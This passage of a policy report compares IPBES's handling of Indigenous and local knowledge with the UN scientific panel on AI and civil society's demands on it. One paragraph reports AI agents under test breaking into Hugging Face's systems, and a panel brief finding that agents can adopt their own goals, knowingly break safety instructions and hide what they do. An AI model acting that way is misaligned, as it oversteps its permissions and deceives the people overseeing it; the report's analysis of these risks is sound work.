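The review also gives a figure of 78 per cent for balanced treatment of knowledge systems and of regions, but the statement respondents saw was narrower. It covered regions, the scientific knowledge in them and the participation of developing countries, and did not mention ILK. The figure therefore cannot show whether respondents thought IPBES balanced ILK fairly against science.

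Scores were lower for how IPBES makes its assessments. About 60 per cent of respondents agreed that it selects experts in a transparent, balanced and inclusive way, and fewer than 60 per cent were satisfied with the place of the social sciences and humanities. Of all respondents, 73 per cent thought the review of drafts was effective, but only 56 per cent did among those closest to the work, the authors and fellows (early-career researchers whom IPBES attaches to an assessment).

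Nearly all the evidence comes from insiders. The survey went to IPBES's own audiences, and the reviewers chose interviewees for their professional insight, experience or long engagement with IPBES. A finance minister who had never read an IPBES summary was unlikely to be in either group. Pacific island states were poorly represented, and most of the exchanges were in English. The review is therefore good evidence of how IPBES works and what its participants think of it, but it provides little evidence of IPBES's authority among people who ignore it.

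The reviewers found that 24 of the 25 members of the Multidisciplinary Expert Panel (MEP) then in office had a background in the natural sciences, and two had expertise in Indigenous and local knowledge. Seventeen were men. They also found that no representative of Indigenous Peoples and local communities had ever sat on the panel. In February 2026 governments elected a new panel for three years, so these figures describe the previous one.

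### Translating the terms

The secretariats of environmental treaties are among IPBES's most important users. Some respondents told the reviewers that IPBES's assessments need "translation" before the secretariats can apply them, because they use IPBES's own conceptual framework and terms.

Some of this translation work is a result of pluralism. IPBES adopted "nature's contributions to people" partly to make room for other views of nature, although most of the field already used "ecosystem services". But an IPBES made up only of ecologists would also have needed a framework, and treaty officials would have had to learn that one too. The Convention on Biological Diversity uses both terms in its 2022 plan, so its officials should have less to translate.

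Treaty bodies had other complaints that have little to do with knowledge systems. They can request an assessment but can then do little more than comment on its scope and drafts, and it may arrive at the wrong point in their own decision cycle. Some respondents also found the summaries too long, complex and academic. In Manchester, the Latin American and Caribbean Group asked for shorter summaries in simpler language, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

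White and Lidskog (2023), in *Pluralism, paralysis, practice*, examined how authors cope with different kinds of knowledge. In 2020 they interviewed 25 people involved in IPBES, including natural and social scientists, Indigenous experts and knowledge holders. They use "paralysis" for any disagreement that interrupts the work, and they identify four points where it occurs.

The first difficulty is organising who does what. One interviewee complained of colleagues who delivered nothing, or something other than what IPBES had commissioned. People also disagree about what to include. IPBES is not supposed to produce new knowledge, and some authors take this to rule out everything except academic literature, while others want to learn from knowledge holders directly. Authors then have to translate the material into something governments can use without telling them what to do. Finally, they may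 disagree about how to communicate the result, because some expect a single scientific message to have more influence and others trust local examples.

White and Lidskog describe three ways to overcome these obstacles. Integrationists try to fit all knowledge into one framework. Parallelists set knowledge systems side by side and look for points where they support each other, as in the Multiple Evidence Base. Pragmatists set aside the philosophical question and use whatever helps them finish the chapter or persuade their audience. One author, a critical social scientist, would not use the phrase "nature's contributions to people" with the US Environmental Protection Agency because "ecosystem services" was already in legal frameworks.

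Integrationists tend to leave local knowledge subordinate to science, and parallelists can suppress real conflicts by treating each knowledge system as isolated. Pragmatists risk ignoring the dispossession many Indigenous peoples have suffered, because raising it would slow the work.

IPBES has never made its authors choose one approach, and White and Lidskog think this may be wise. A single rule might speed up the work, but it would alienate some of the people IPBES needs, while loose guidance lets authors pick whatever suits the problem. Their reasoning is plausible, but loose guidance can also make an assessment somewhat less coherent. Two chapters can judge the same kind of evidence by different standards, and a reader may not notice. White and Lidskog also point out that the looseness creates "hiding places" where an unpopular opinion can escape scrutiny.

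Their study identifies where pluralism can slow an assessment down, but not whether it has, because they did not measure delays or say how often the disagreements occur. Colleagues who deliver the wrong thing are also common in any large volunteer project. The clearest burden they found falls on the few people who have sustained IPBES's culture of respect for ILK by trying out methods and standing up to colleagues who do not value such knowledge. This work is mostly invisible and comes on top of their other duties.

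### Policy uptake and the comparison with the IPCC

IPBES keeps a database where governments and stakeholders can record uses of its work. By late October 2025 it held 617 entries. Among the entries Stott and colleagues mention, Japan cites IPBES assessments when its cabinet approves the national biodiversity strategy, the European Union updated its list of invasive species after an IPBES assessment, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo set up a national platform.

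The Global Assessment is the most important case. According to Stott and colleagues, its account of the direct and indirect drivers of biodiversity loss informed both the EU's biodiversity strategy and the 2022 Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework.

The reported cases are good evidence that governments use IPBES, but weak evidence about why. People enter cases voluntarily, so the total depends on who reports them, and nobody records when a ministry reads a summary but doesn't act on it. Few of the cases are obviously connected to Indigenous and local knowledge. An official updating a list of invasive species wants to know which species are spreading, and would probably have used the same findings from a body with narrower participation.

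The 2022 framework is a partial exception, because governments adopted the paired vocabularies as well as the findings. Stott and colleagues report that UNEP, the Arctic Council and the IPCC have recognised IPBES's efforts to produce knowledge jointly with Indigenous Peoples and local communities. The secretariat of the UN Convention to Combat Desertification singled out IPBES's approach to Indigenous and local knowledge as relevant to its own work.

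In *Knowing like a global expert organization*, Maud Borie and colleagues (2021) argue that the IPCC aims for a "view from nowhere" and IPBES for a "view from everywhere". The IPCC starts from mathematical models of the whole planet, sums up the result in a global average temperature and then works out what this means for particular places. IPBES tries to build a global picture from many local ones. Borie and colleagues add that both fall short and end up with a view from somewhere, because powerful participants influence them.

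The IPCC and IPBES also develop scenarios differently. The IPCC's scenarios explore where present trends might lead, for instance under renewed nationalism or growing inequality. At an IPBES workshop in Auckland, participants started with futures they would like to see, including one in which rivers have legal rights, so that others could work out how to get there. Scenarios of this kind help people discuss what they want, but the IPCC's are more useful to a government preparing for what may happen, such as one deciding how high to build a sea wall.

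Borie and colleagues see the biggest contrast between IPBES and the IPCC in how they handle disagreement. They cite a 1990s dispute in the IPCC over economists' estimates of the cost of climate change. The economists' method gave a life in a rich country a higher monetary value than a life in a poor one, and India was among the governments that objected when these valuations reached the summary. The experts who wrote the chapter defended the method as accepted economics. Michael Grubb, another IPCC author, later wrote that the governments had been "basically right". A narrow circle of experts can therefore also damage an assessment's authority if it treats a choice that other people regard as moral as a technical one.

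IPBES, on their account, brings such conflicts into its own work, as it did when it put Mother Earth and ecosystem services into one diagram. But this contrast is too simple, because IPBES's attempt to include more perspectives also set off a public quarrel over nature's contributions to people, which broke out in scientific journals in 2018.

Borie and colleagues conclude that there is "to date no evidence" that IPBES's pluralism makes it less effective than the IPCC. This carefully worded conclusion should be read narrowly. The study compared how the two bodies produce knowledge, not what governments did with it, so it could hardly have found such evidence. Most of the interviews on IPBES date from 2012 to 2014, before IPBES had published an assessment. Borie and her co-author Mike Hulme had also been arguing for a more plural IPBES for years. The conclusion is still useful because it puts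 some burden of proof on those who assume that a single voice is always more persuasive.

### Harder negotiations over summaries

Respondents told Stott and colleagues that governments' talks over summaries for policymakers are becoming longer and more adversarial, and that delegates challenge some of the scientific findings. If pluralism were to blame, the worst arguments should be about Indigenous and local knowledge (ILK), world views and rights.

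At the Windhoek session in December 2024, governments had to approve summaries of two assessments. The Transformative Change Assessment included passages on colonialism and the rights of Mother Earth, while the Nexus Assessment covered the links between biodiversity, water, food and health. Delegates argued heatedly over transformative change, but the Nexus Assessment came closer to failing. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2024) described its working group as "on the brink of collapse" at one point, even though governments had doubled the time for it. IISD called the whole session unprecedentedly challenging, and several member states spoke of a "loss of trust". The summary that came closer to failing was therefore the one less openly about ways of knowing. This is only a rough test, since the two assessments differed in many other respects and delegates were tired and short of time for both.

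Earth Negotiations Bulletin listed seven groups of passages in the business summary that divided governments in Manchester in 2026. Three concerned the rights or knowledge of people outside government and academic science: the consent of Indigenous Peoples and local communities, the sharing of benefits from genetic resources, and citizen science. The other four concerned finance for harmful industries, trade-distorting subsidies, how much responsibility companies bear, and how biodiversity loss is connected with climate change and pollution. Wider participation thus added to the disagreements among governments, but there would have been many without it.

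White and Lidskog's interviews suggest the same. They report that authors usually deal with the problems of combining knowledge systems before anyone drafts the summary. By the time governments arrive, the disputes are mostly about interests.

A comparison with the seventh Global Environment Outlook, UNEP's general assessment of the environment, supports this reading. In 2025 governments failed to agree on a summary for the Outlook, and UNEP published the report without one. The disputed subjects included fossil fuels and plastics, which governments would have fought over whoever had written the text. The comparison is imperfect, because holders of Indigenous knowledge were also consulted for the Outlook. But it shows that talks can fail over ordinary economic interests, and it makes IPBES's record of approving every summary look better.

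Scheduling causes part of the strain at IPBES. Small delegations cannot attend two meetings at once, and interpreters are scarce in the evenings. The Manchester session, which had one summary to approve, went more smoothly. Governments have two more summaries to consider at their next session, in the second half of 2027, and expect to take them up one after the other.

### Spending above income

IPBES has been spending 7 to 8 million dollars a year, while its income in recent years has been between 4 and 7 million. It could cover the difference from a reserve of about 10 million dollars, built up from large one-off gifts and savings during the pandemic. Stott and colleagues expected income to stay near the bottom of its recent range and the reserve to run out around 2028, when governments are due to receive the second global assessment. Only about 20 of the more than 150 member states contribute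 regularly.

These figures appeared two months before the United States announced its withdrawal from IPBES. The withdrawal has widened an existing gap. There is little reason to think that pluralism provoked it, since the United States is also leaving the IPCC, which has relied far more on peer-reviewed science.

The pledges announced in Manchester came to well under the 2.5 million dollars a year that IPBES's chair wanted. France offered an extra 300,000 euros, Japan 200,000 dollars and the United Kingdom 500,000 pounds. The United Kingdom's pledge was less than half of what it had paid in 2025. Governments also put off choosing a new assessment, although many of them wanted one on pollution. They did so partly because of money, and partly because they wanted to make more use of existing assessments and have time to consider the review.

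IPBES pays for people from eligible countries to attend the dialogue workshops on ILK. It also covers about half the cost of the UNESCO unit that supports this work, and UNESCO covers the rest. But others bear much of the cost of participation. Experts work unpaid, and Indigenous representatives often have to find their own money to attend the Plenary. IPBES's rules also make it hard to fund people from developed countries, so a Sámi herder from Norway may have more trouble getting to a workshop than a herder from Kenya.

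IPBES also saves money on translation and interpretation, which disadvantages the people who need them. In Manchester, the Democratic Republic of the Congo complained that some negotiating sessions had been held only in English and that the full summary was not available in all six UN languages when the Plenary came to approve it.

The deficit seems more likely to reduce participation than to have been caused by it. If the money does not come in, Stott and colleagues expect IPBES to have to consider fewer or later assessments, or fewer and smaller face-to-face meetings. Yet many regard the dialogue workshops, which combine discussion with visits to communities, as the most effective way to bring ILK into an assessment. Online meetings are cheaper, but they are of little use to elders who have a poor connection and speak no English.

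### How much inclusion there has been

The drawbacks of wider participation may have been modest so far because inclusion has been modest too. Stott and colleagues cite three relevant studies from 2025. Wiegleb and Bruns, in *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, and Lambertucci and colleagues found that the regions and disciplines of the selected authors do not match the topics they assess, with gaps in the social sciences, the humanities and local perspectives. McElwee compared IPBES with the IPCC in *A tale of two panels* and found that IPBES had moved towards an overall balance of men and women, but not in senior roles such as coordinating lead author.

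These findings fit the make-up of the expert panel, where 24 of the 25 members are natural scientists. Although the panel oversees workshops, it has not gone very far in changing who judges knowledge. White and Lidskog likewise found that Indigenous knowledge holders' direct participation had mostly been in dialogues that reviewed work in progress or checked published findings.

According to Future Earth's *Indigenous Inclusion in Science-Policy*, Kyle Whyte, an Indigenous philosopher and US science envoy, argued at the opening of the 2023 Plenary that Indigenous and local communities should be able to establish their own knowledge systems within IPBES, beyond answering requests for input. In a later interview, he said that the communities have to benefit from the work because knowledge holders answer to them. He said knowledge holders should also gain what scientists do, such as contacts,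 learning and career satisfaction.

This criticism weakens the complaint that pluralism has already damaged IPBES, since there has been too little pluralism to do much harm. But it also means that anyone worried about the drawbacks of going further cannot take reassurance from IPBES's record, which covers only consultation at a few workshops for each assessment, with scientists still in charge of the text. Sharing control of the questions and conclusions would take longer, as it did for the biodiversity convention's plan on customary use, and governments might find the results harder to approve.

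The review's recommendations include using Indigenous and local knowledge earlier and more consistently, and funding fairer participation. Governments have asked for a costed proposal to carry out the recommendations, which they plan to consider at their session in late 2027. The proposal may give them their first real estimate of what fuller inclusion would cost.

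## The UN scientific panel on AI and the groups asking to be heard

Thirteen years after IPBES was founded, governments set up a UN body to assess artificial intelligence (AI), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI panel). Like IPBES, it reviews existing research and does none of its own. Its members first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report that July. Civil society groups want more influence over how governments deal with AI, but the panel has very few rules about whom it must listen to. Some of these groups also speak for workers and communities harmed by the industry.

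### Forty members and a four-page resolution

Governments set out the panel's task in a UN General Assembly resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel must publish a report each year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and it can add thematic briefs when its members see a need. These texts should inform government policy without prescribing it. The mandate excludes military uses of AI. The panel can also set up working groups.

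According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered an open call for members in autumn 2025. The UN Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 to serve for three years in a personal capacity. The selection criteria were outstanding expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and a balance of regions and of women and men. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN staff cannot serve.

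The UN AI panel was more open than IPBES in that people could apply for themselves, whereas IPBES takes nominations from governments and qualified organisations. But selecting members for expertise in AI favours people who study or build it over people who know it because an employer or a welfare office uses it on them.

Most members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI are university researchers, and most of those are computer scientists. The panel's *Panel Members* also lists a philosopher, a physician and a specialist in children's rights online. Four members work mainly for Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce, and another is a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank. None of the 40 entries mentions a trade union or an Indigenous organisation, though the entries are too short to rule out such ties.

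The panel's regional balance is based on members' nationalities. The members from Senegal, Latvia, Iran and Saint Kitts and Nevis all work at American universities. Others work closer to home, such as Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria, who co-founded Masakhane, a network of researchers working on African languages.

One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. In March 2026 the members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

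Candidates had to disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their independence, and members must keep disclosing them. IPBES has created a committee to examine such disclosures, but governments did not create one for the panel in the resolution or specify when a member must stay out of a discussion.

### Who approves the panel's text

The biggest difference from IPBES is that governments neither negotiate nor approve what the panel writes. Its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", according to the FAQ. The co-chairs report to the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear governments' views.

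Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the disagreement over the panel in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to help guide the panel and be more involved in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they passed a vague resolution. IPBES and the IPCC each have a plenary of member states that sets the rules for preparing reports and handling conflicts of interest, but the AI panel has no such body.

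Oweke negotiated for one side, but the resolution confirms the main point, since it gives governments' nominations only "due consideration". The two sides agreed more readily that the panel needed protection from large technology companies. Oweke doubts that it has that protection because of where four of its members work.

The arrangement lets the panel avoid the bargaining that changed "must respect" to "should recognize and respect" in IPBES's business assessment. It also gives outsiders fewer formal ways to respond to drafts. An organisation that disagrees with an IPBES draft can send comments and later read the authors' published replies. The resolution has only one clause on outside advice about the UN AI panel's drafts, under which the panel "may also consult informally with external experts". A draft resolution that the United Nations (2025) circulated that July had almost the same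 wording. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed an advisory council that could review the annual report, but governments did not create one.

In its FAQ, the panel answers the question of how stakeholders can engage with it by repeating the clause on external experts and promising more information on its website. "Expert" is a narrower category than "stakeholder". A warehouse worker whose shifts are set by software would have to count as an expert to fit the clause, and even then the panel could choose not to consult them.

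### A report written in three months

According to the preliminary report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the members wrote it over one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The report provides a basis for "wider consultation with external experts", so that consultation comes after publication. The short timetable explains much of this. Even IPBES's fast track took more than two years.

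Three people from the United Nations University helped with the editing and drafting, and nine rapporteurs came from UN bodies, including UNESCO and the UN human rights office. None came from the International Labour Organization, the UN agency in which unions and employers vote alongside governments.

The report's 386 references include journal articles, preprints, surveys, UN agency publications, AI companies' own documents and some news stories. The panel writes that evidence on AI's effects comes mostly from high-income, English-language settings. Economic studies concentrate on advanced economies, large firms and formal jobs, and policy based on them may not suit the places where two thirds of the world's workers live.

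Even where the data are good, the results differ. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15 per cent relative to others. Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel takes this as evidence that the same technology can have different results under different institutions, and concludes that research does not yet clearly show how AI affects work.

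Its best example of what is missing concerns language. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but AI developers train and test their models on a small fraction of them. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". An evaluator in California might never find that mistake, which any Tigrinya-speaking nurse would spot at once.

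The panel also lists areas in which it cannot draw confident conclusions. Besides work, they include the environment, where companies and governments lack a standard way to measure and report AI's use of energy, water and minerals, and the supply chain, from mining through data annotation to the disposal of hardware. The people affected have a lot to say about these subjects. IPBES had the same difficulty with the literature on transformative change, where few studies of who drives change mentioned Indigenous Peoples. A panel that is only allowed to review existing research will reproduce the gaps in that research unless it looks for other material.

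Members disagree about some points in the report, but readers cannot tell which ones. According to its disclaimer, the report represents "a broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI offers its full 58-page report in English and French on its *Preliminary Report* page, along with the executive summary in all six UN languages. That is better than IPBES managed in Manchester, but only the summary is available in languages such as Spanish and Arabic.

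In September 2026 the panel published its first thematic brief. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent is an AI system that plans and acts towards a goal with little human supervision. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can reliably control such agents. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it found that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.

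The brief appeared within months, as an "advance unedited version", while world leaders were gathering in New York. IPBES could not have produced an assessment that quickly, and the panel did not have time to hold a round of dialogue workshops.

### Criticism of the method and the definition

A week after the report came out, Tucker, Dignum and three colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (2026) that the panel had not shown how it secures its independence. They complain that the panel published no method for choosing topics or settling disagreements, and no declarations of its members' interests. It named its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but did not disclose the amounts or conditions. They stress that none of this is evidence of capture.

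They also think the panel smoothed over disagreement that its mandate is to document, and that it relied on evidence from AI developers after warning readers about such evidence. They ask why the panel puts catastrophic risks and the most advanced models first and gives much less attention to the unequal effects of systems already in use.

The complaint about missing declarations is hard to answer, since other scientific committees publish theirs or have a standing committee check them. The other criticisms have mixed merit. Tucker and colleagues wonder whether governments might filter the panel's findings, a question the FAQ answers. The panel does set out disagreement in places, for instance between economists whose forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ by a factor of ten. One of their examples of "developer-adjacent" evidence, the estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete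 doubles every four to seven months, comes from METR, which evaluates AI models but does not build them. Their criticism better fits the report's account of AI's hacking abilities, much of which came from Anthropic and concerned its own model. Virginia Dignum, one of the five, is hardly an opponent of the panel, since she sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it.

Eryk Salvaggio objected to the panel's definition of AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compares this with earlier definitions by the OECD and the European Union and finds that the definitions have gradually stopped mentioning the people who design and train the systems. Policymakers who adopt the panel's wording may then overlook who is responsible for harm.

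Definitions do have such effects, as Bolivia argued about "ecosystem services" in 2012. But Salvaggio weakens his own charge by quoting the panel's statement that the main causes of harm are decisions about design and deployment. The definition leaves out companies, but elsewhere in the report the panel writes that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release.

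The panel's decision to make general-purpose AI its main topic has received less notice. That category includes chatbots and the models behind them, but it excludes many of the systems that score loan applications or flag welfare claims, because those were built for one task. People subject to these systems might have chosen a different main topic, but the panel did not consult widely before choosing this one.

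### The first Global Dialogue

The resolution also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of up to two days. The panel presents its report there, and governments and "all relevant stakeholders" discuss AI. The Dialogue cannot make rules.

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 stakeholder organisations. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by three academic lawyers, puts the number of participants at more than 4,200.

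Stakeholders had more prominent roles at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance than observers have at an IPBES Plenary. According to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*, the co-chairs invited both governments and stakeholders to apply to lead the thematic discussions. Rebecca Finlay, head of the non-profit Partnership on AI, co-led the discussion on safe and secure AI. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) argues that the roadmap for dealing with AI's risks already exists. Raman Jit Singh Chima of the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a civil society network, spoke in the segment meant for senior government figures. The network published his speech as *APC's keynote address at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026*.

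These roles let stakeholders be heard, but there was little to decide. The Dialogue's outcome is a summary by its two co-chairs, which nobody negotiates line by line. This makes it easier to include what a campaign group said, but governments can also ignore it more easily.

Governments had put human rights on the Dialogue's agenda in the resolution, but they disagreed about how much the subject should matter. EJIL: Talk! compared written statements and found no reference to human rights in those of Türkiye, Japan, or the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for developing countries. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay all wanted AI grounded in international human rights law. Access to the technology was the recurring theme across the statements. Word counts from prepared statements are a rough guide to what a government will support, but they suggest that the groups asking for a rights-based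 approach cannot rely on a majority.

The co-chairs' summary appeared in September. Its recurring themes include closing the gaps between countries, protecting human rights and children, and working with many kinds of stakeholders. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* quotes the co-chairs' view that countries need the capacity to use and govern AI, "not access alone", a point the panel had already made in its report.

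### What civil society asked for

Most of the civil society documents from 2026 are about the Dialogue and AI governance as a whole. The panel comes up less often.

Two coalitions based mainly in developing countries made the most far-reaching demands. In the Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), they argue that a few American and Chinese corporations dominate AI while communities in the South supply labour, minerals, land, energy and water without a say in the results. They wanted the Dialogue to commit to five things:

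- an end to what they call AI extractivism
- "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate law under which all countries have duties but richer ones have more
- action against corporate impunity in the data and AI supply chains
- rules on data that are fair to all parts of the world
- investment in publicly owned computing power

These are policy demands, which neither a scientific panel nor a two-day meeting without binding powers could grant. But they imply different research questions. The panel began with AI models' test scores, whereas an assessment focused on extraction would begin with mines, data workers and water supplies.

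The Global Network Initiative, which works on rights and technology, runs the Multistakeholder Approaches to Participation in AI Governance project (MAP-AI) jointly with a research centre at National Law University Delhi. MAP-AI's members had made submissions to the Dialogue, and the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) describes a meeting they held in Geneva straight after it. In October MAP-AI (2026) published an open letter, endorsed by 80 organisations and experts, on making human rights central to AI governance.

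The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* praised the co-chairs for bringing in diverse stakeholders, set out points that civil society wanted in the official summary, and recommended ways to make the second Dialogue more inclusive.

The table sorts these requests by kind, and adds the one from Umeå because it concerns the panel directly.

| Who asked | What they wanted | Kind of request | Result so far |
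|---|---|---|---|
| Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance | Five policy commitments, starting with an end to extractivism | A say over the questions | No binding commitments; the co-chairs' summary mentions gaps between countries |
| MAP-AI | Human rights at the centre of AI governance | A say over the questions | Partly met: the panel covers human rights, but governments disagree about them |
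| Global Network Initiative | Recognition in the official summary and a more inclusive second Dialogue | Use of its evidence; consultation | The summary includes work with stakeholders as a theme; the second Dialogue is still to come |
| Tucker and colleagues | Published evidence submissions, minority positions and replies to expert feedback | Use of outside evidence | Not part of the preliminary report |

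None of these requests is for seats on the panel. Developing countries' negotiators made the clearest attempt to gain a share of control, seeking more influence over nominations, but they largely failed. Campaigners may not have asked for seats because all 40 were already filled when most of these documents appeared. They may also care more about what governments do than about who reviews the literature. If so, they could be underestimating the panel, because officials tend to act on the problems that assessments describe.

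### Workers and communities

Training an AI model takes a lot of human work. People label images, rate a chatbot's answers and filter out violent material so that the model does not repeat it. The Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance call this labour "devalued" and "dehumanising", and their demand for action on supply chains would cover it. The demand is for policy on the workers' behalf and does not include a seat or a hearing for them.

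The panel has acknowledged that it knows too little about this subject, and data annotation is part of the supply chain it wants researchers to investigate further. But its examples of future thematic briefs are the environment, child safety, the effectiveness of governance instruments, and fields such as finance and the courts. Work is not among them, although the panel says the list is open. Annotators could tell the panel about their pay, their targets and the material they have to look at, much of which will not be in journals.

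People who live near data centres are in a similar position. The panel reports that AI's growing use of energy and water does disproportionate damage in the global South, and that nobody measures it in a standard way. A resident who has kept a record of the local water supply since a data centre opened has evidence on this point but no formal way to submit it. The two coalitions' statement also mentions land and water, but as a complaint about who bears the burden.

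The panel writes that many systems used to make automated decisions about people are too opaque, which makes it hard to hold anyone legally accountable and blocks access to a remedy. People subject to these decisions mostly know how a decision went wrong in their own case. A few hundred similar cases of wrongly refused benefits would be worth examining, even though one case proves little about a system. Similarly, hundreds of observations from hunters and herders were more useful to the Global Assessment than any single one.

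Indigenous communities are also concerned about who decides whether others may use their knowledge. The panel recommends targeted investment and public data sets for languages that AI serves badly. Mennatallah El-Assady, a member of the panel, told Lennon and Mohamed (2026), in *Putting humans at the centre*, that she also wants models to incorporate more cultures and languages. Many speakers would welcome that, but others may not want a company to train a model on their elders' recordings at all, just as the Guna did not want their imagery on cocoa products without permission. Consulting these communities about how best to use their knowledge would not address their concern.

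### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, another assessment of AI for governments, which concentrates on the risks of general-purpose AI. Its second edition appeared in February 2026. More than 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN nominate experts to an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but the writers decide the final content. The editors have also taken comments from companies and civil society organisations before publication. However, most of the people invited to comment already work on AI policy, and they do not choose the questions the report addresses.

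The UN AI panel relied on the Safety Report for several of its claims, including the one it emphasized most, that governments need evidence before they act but may have to act before it exists. This overlap makes sense because the panel had only three months to write, but a government that finds the same warning in both reports should not treat one as independent confirmation of the other.

### The timetable for 2027

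The panel's next annual report is due for the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The panel has promised consultations before then but has not published rules for them. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that the new co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must also hold talks between governments to agree on priorities for governing AI. The resolution requires them to take contributions from other stakeholders into account. In September 2027 governments will review the agreement that led to the panel and the Dialogue, and they can use that review to decide whether to keep the present terms of reference.

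## Whether IPBES's methods would suit an AI panel

Before the UN AI panel existed, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) named IPBES, the IPCC and the panel that assesses ozone depletion as possible models for a body that would convene experts and help them reach consensus on AI. In *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) also recommend IPBES's distinctive practice of drawing on many kinds of knowledge. They want new scientific panels to use local knowledge, social science and information from companies, because knowledge also exists "in communities and among everyday people".

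The case for adopting IPBES's methods rests on four premises:

1. Workers, users and affected communities know things about AI that published research lacks.
2. A panel can gather that knowledge and check it.
3. Findings that draw on it win wider acceptance.
4. The cost in time and coherence is bearable.

The AI panel could try many of these methods without asking governments. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, its two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs must work out its procedures themselves.

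### What people learn from using AI and working on it

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives some support to the idea that outsiders know things researchers have missed. In its July report, it writes that medical AI tools can pass clinical tests and still fail when nobody has considered local infrastructure and patients' circumstances. It also wants evaluators to test the whole system in use, including the people who use it, not just the model. A nurse who knows that the clinic's connection fails every afternoon has information that such a test needs. But the parties the panel lists for "structured dialogue" about AI are leading developers, governments and scientists.

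The same report contains a warning about relying on users. In a 2025 experiment in Türkiye, nearly a thousand secondary school students practised mathematics with or without AI. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice than those without AI, and those with a tutoring system that gave only hints did 127 per cent better. But in a later test, the students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot did worse. If interviewed during practice, they would probably have said that the chatbot was helping them learn.

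People can therefore report reliably on what a system told them, what their job requires or how an office treated their complaint, but less reliably on effects that only a comparison group can reveal. The premise is sound for the first kind of knowledge, which includes much of what the panel lacks on labour and automated decisions.

### Gathering the evidence and checking it

IPBES has working methods for collecting such material. IIED's *Engaging meaningfully with Indigenous Knowledges to transform IPCC assessments* (2026), a briefing from a London research institute, recommends several of them to the IPCC, including the open calls for contributions. IPBES also publishes the proceedings of its dialogues once Indigenous participants have validated them, so that authors can cite them. The briefing draws on interviews with only nine IPCC and IPBES authors. All are experienced in this work and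 know the methods well, but they are hardly neutral about them. Sandra Díaz, for example, helped design IPBES's conceptual framework.

Even the IPCC, which gives priority to peer-reviewed literature, allows other sources. The IPCC (2026) writes in the preface to a workshop report that it has in practice engaged with Indigenous, local and "practitioner" knowledge. "Practitioner" would describe the knowledge of a nurse or a data worker better than any term IPBES uses.

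In some ways the AI panel would find it easier to check claims than IPBES does. A data worker and a doctor usually mean the same thing by an injury, so the panel would rarely have to validate one knowledge system by another's standards. Researchers can compare a claim about pay with payslips, and they can check a complaint about automated benefit decisions by submitting test applications that differ in one detail.

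AI also creates a new problem for open calls for evidence. The panel describes "synthetic consensus", the use of AI to produce large amounts of text that imitates broad public agreement. Someone could easily send thousands of invented testimonies in response to an open call. IPBES did not face this problem when it asked beekeepers for material in 2014. The AI panel would need unions, clinics or community organisations to confirm that contributors exist, and would have to avoid treating the number of submissions as evidence.

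A larger obstacle is that much of the evidence belongs to companies, including usage logs, internal test results and contracts with labelling firms. A call for contributions does not oblige them to send anything. IPBES lets communities decide what they will share, which protects them from people who would take their knowledge. The same rule would let an AI company withhold records of harm it had caused.

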